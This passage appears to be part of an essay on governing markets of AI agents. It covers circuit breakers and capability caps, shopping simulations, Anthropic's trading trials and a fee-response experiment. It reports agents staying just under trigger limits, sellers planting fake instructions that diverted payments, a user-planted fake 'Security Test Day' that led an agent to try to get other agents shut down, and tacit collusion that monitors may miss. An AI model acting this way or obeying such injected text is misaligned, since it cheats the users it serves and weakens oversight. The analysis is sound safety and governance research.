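Exchanges pause trading when prices move too sharply, as one did during the 2010 flash crash. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for agent markets. One could be triggered when transactions suddenly increase, or when a group of agents takes over too many resources or creates new tools unusually fast. The market might first raise charges or limit requests for the agents involved. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone had worked out what was happening.

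An agent that knows the limit can stay just below it, for instance by spreading its transactions over a longer period. The researchers therefore want to keep some of the triggers secret, though honest agents would then not know which behaviour to avoid. Fees, by contrast, change an agent's behaviour only if the agent can predict them.

A single limit may also be wrong for some problems. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained trading programs to behave as rational traders, manipulators or followers of the crowd, and ran a pilot on price data for three cryptocurrencies. Crowd-followers produced the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators produced the fewest but most persistent. A breaker with one limit for everyone might repeatedly interrupt stress that would soon have ended anyway. Zheng favours rules designed for each kind of behaviour, but a regulator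 would first have to identify the behaviour, and manipulators have good reason to disguise theirs.

Capability caps are meant to prevent a group of agents from becoming much more powerful before people can respond. Some would always be in force, such as a rule that agents that run code must go through a monitored gateway to reach agents that handle data. Others would take effect when an agent created many new agents or when success rates on test tasks suddenly jumped. The market could then isolate the agents involved and ration their computing power. In an emergency, it could switch off tools that let agents modify themselves, or require bonds so large that trading stopped.

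Improvements that people want may trigger these caps. A better way of dividing up scientific work could at first look the same as the beginning of a dangerous concentration of ability. Caps can also miss a patchwork whose members each stay within their limits, so Tomašev and colleagues also propose monitoring the network of connections between agents. They do not specify how large a jump should trigger a cap.

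### Shopping in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models behave when agents represent both buyers and sellers. In the larger markets, assistants shopped for 100 imaginary customers among 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The assistants could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

An order that met all of the customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the items to her, and any other order was worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants tacos that cost $10 on average, in a restaurant with live music. A suitable meal is worth $20 to her, so she gains $11 if the assistant pays $9 for it. If the assistant pays $9 at a restaurant without live music, she loses $9.

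When the software gave each assistant the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. Totals were lower when the assistants had to search for themselves, but the leading models still did better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the other requirements.

Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market reduced the total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so it might have done better on another setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

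The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. They rarely chose the third. When offers differ in quality, a better one that arrives late has little chance, so sellers would gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices. The market could correct this by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. This might work, since the leading models showed little preference for any position in a list of search results in a separate test with three identical businesses.

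Some businesses in the experiment tried to deceive the assistants with fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as instructions to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller models were easier to deceive, and often sent all their payments to businesses that used the fake instructions.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. The simulation was also static, so customers could not learn from a bad purchase and dishonest businesses did not get a bad reputation. The simulation shows why a market might need a reputation system, but it does not show whether one would work.

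### Trading snowboards and books

Two trials by the AI company Anthropic used real people's belongings. In Project Deal, 69 employees in San Francisco each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated for a week without help. MPost's *AI Vs AI In The Marketplace* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* adds that participants rated the deals 4 on average, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

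Anthropic ran four versions of this market, according to Inc. Russia, and employees exchanged goods in only one of them. Comparing the versions showed that stronger models sold the same items for more money. People with weaker agents seldom noticed that they had done worse. This is a problem for auctions with equal budgets, because a person could start with the same credits as everyone else and get less for them without realizing it. Customers also can't put pressure on the makers of weak agents if they can't tell the agents are weak.

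The second trial, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. An agent then traded on their behalf. Each employee also ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The agents traded well with what they knew, and the results fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. An owner, like Hayek's person on the spot, has knowledge that is hard to pass on, and five minutes was too short to convey enough of it.

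Anthropic then repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's bargaining results more than the instructions did. Instructions had also made little difference in Project Deal. But in Fish and colleagues' experiments, small changes in wording changed prices a lot, so the importance of instructions probably depends on the task. Both of Anthropic's trials used its own staff and models, and the stakes were low. People may give an agent much better information when it is buying a house than when it is choosing a summer read.

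### Agents that respond in jumps

Anyone who sets a fee or a reward needs to know how much a small increase will change behaviour. The second part of Qian's experiment tested this with groups of 20 agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. An ordinary reward rose from nothing at position 0 to a peak at position 12, then declined. The experimenter wanted the agents to go to position 0, which offered a bonus instead. Agents also earned 1 for being in the same position as their neighbours.

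The theory under test predicts that

average distance from position 0 ∝ Vg/γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions, g is the strength of the ordinary reward and γ is the bonus. If V stays the same, doubling the bonus should halve the distance. Qian ran nine combinations of reward and bonus eight times each. The table shows the average distance for each combination.

| Bonus at position 0 | Peak reward of 3 | Peak reward of 8.4 | Peak reward of 24 |
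|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents went to position 0 in every run. Otherwise, they usually gathered at or near position 12. When the two payments were fairly close, chance could decide the outcome. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the peak and one ended almost exactly at position 0.

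Qian calls the variance "goal dispersion", although it measures where the agents went rather than what they wanted. Agents spread evenly over the positions would have a variance of 21.25. The theory applies only to agents that stay spread out, so Qian decided in advance that testing it required a variance of at least 5.31. The variance fell below that in all 72 runs, with a highest value of 4.85, so the theory went untested.

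In a smaller follow-up that Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 had no clear effect. Cutting the strength of the ordinary reward by the same amount, from 0.7 to 0.2, sent every agent to position 0 in all eight runs. But the comparison was uneven, because the cut reduced the peak reward by 6, from 8.4 to 2.4, while the bonus rose by only 0.5.

The experiment's setup helps explain the jumps. The agents were identical and could see the payments, so they all had reason to switch at the same point. The extra payment for staying together also encouraged them to gather in one place.

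A mixed population can respond gradually to a fee even if each agent changes its behaviour abruptly. Suppose ten agents add redundant data, each earning a different amount between 1p and 10p per entry. Each time the fee rises by a penny, roughly one more agent stops. If all ten earn 5p instead, they all continue at a fee of 4p and stop at 6p. Qian's result therefore matters most for markets in which many agents run on the same model. A regulator who raised a fee slightly in such a market and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that fees do not work.

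### Whether a market is easier to govern than a mind

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Regulators could watch transactions and change the rules without having to understand how an opaque mind works. A market can freeze a payment or slow down trading even if no one knows why an agent acted as it did. The law can also hold a company responsible for what its employees do together, which offers a precedent for holding a group of agents responsible.

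*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of oversight that could keep up with the agents. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, a second set of programs could temporarily freeze accounts while gathering evidence, and people would handle the hardest cases. All three levels would rely on records that nobody could alter.

Even a complete record may not reveal collusion, because sellers can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also look for suspicious patterns in outcomes. But prices that rise together could reflect collusion or just higher costs.

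Using a market still leaves the problem of aligning individual agents. The second layer of the proposal requires each agent to be aligned, resistant to attack and possible to switch off. Agents can also change after passing a test. In *Agents of Chaos*, a user persuaded an agent to write its own rules in a document that the user could edit. The user then added a fake holiday, "Agents' Security Test Day", which led the agent to try to get other agents shut down.

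Stopping a market may be harder than stopping a single system. A developer can turn off a model that runs on its own computers, but a task that agents have divided among several companies continues until someone finds and stops every part. The proposal would track all the parts, but only if everyone involved cooperates.

People may also become the bottleneck. In Clark's summary, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the ability to check work will become scarce as doing the work becomes cheap. Agents might then produce results that score well on every measure but are not what anyone wanted. The paper offers a theory without evidence, and Clark suspects that AI wrote parts of it, but its argument applies to the three-level system. If human reviewers see only what the monitors flag, they will miss whatever the monitors were not built to detect.

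Central safeguards also create a risk, because whoever controls the register of identities, the bonds and the emergency switches can exclude competitors or disable the protections. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture these systems. Dividing control among several bodies would make capture harder but could slow the response to an emergency.

The case for markets is strongest where one organisation can see every transaction and nobody can easily trade elsewhere. A university running an energy market on its own campus could meet both conditions, since it owns the meters and can disconnect any agent that breaks the rules. Nobody has that control over agents trading across the open internet.
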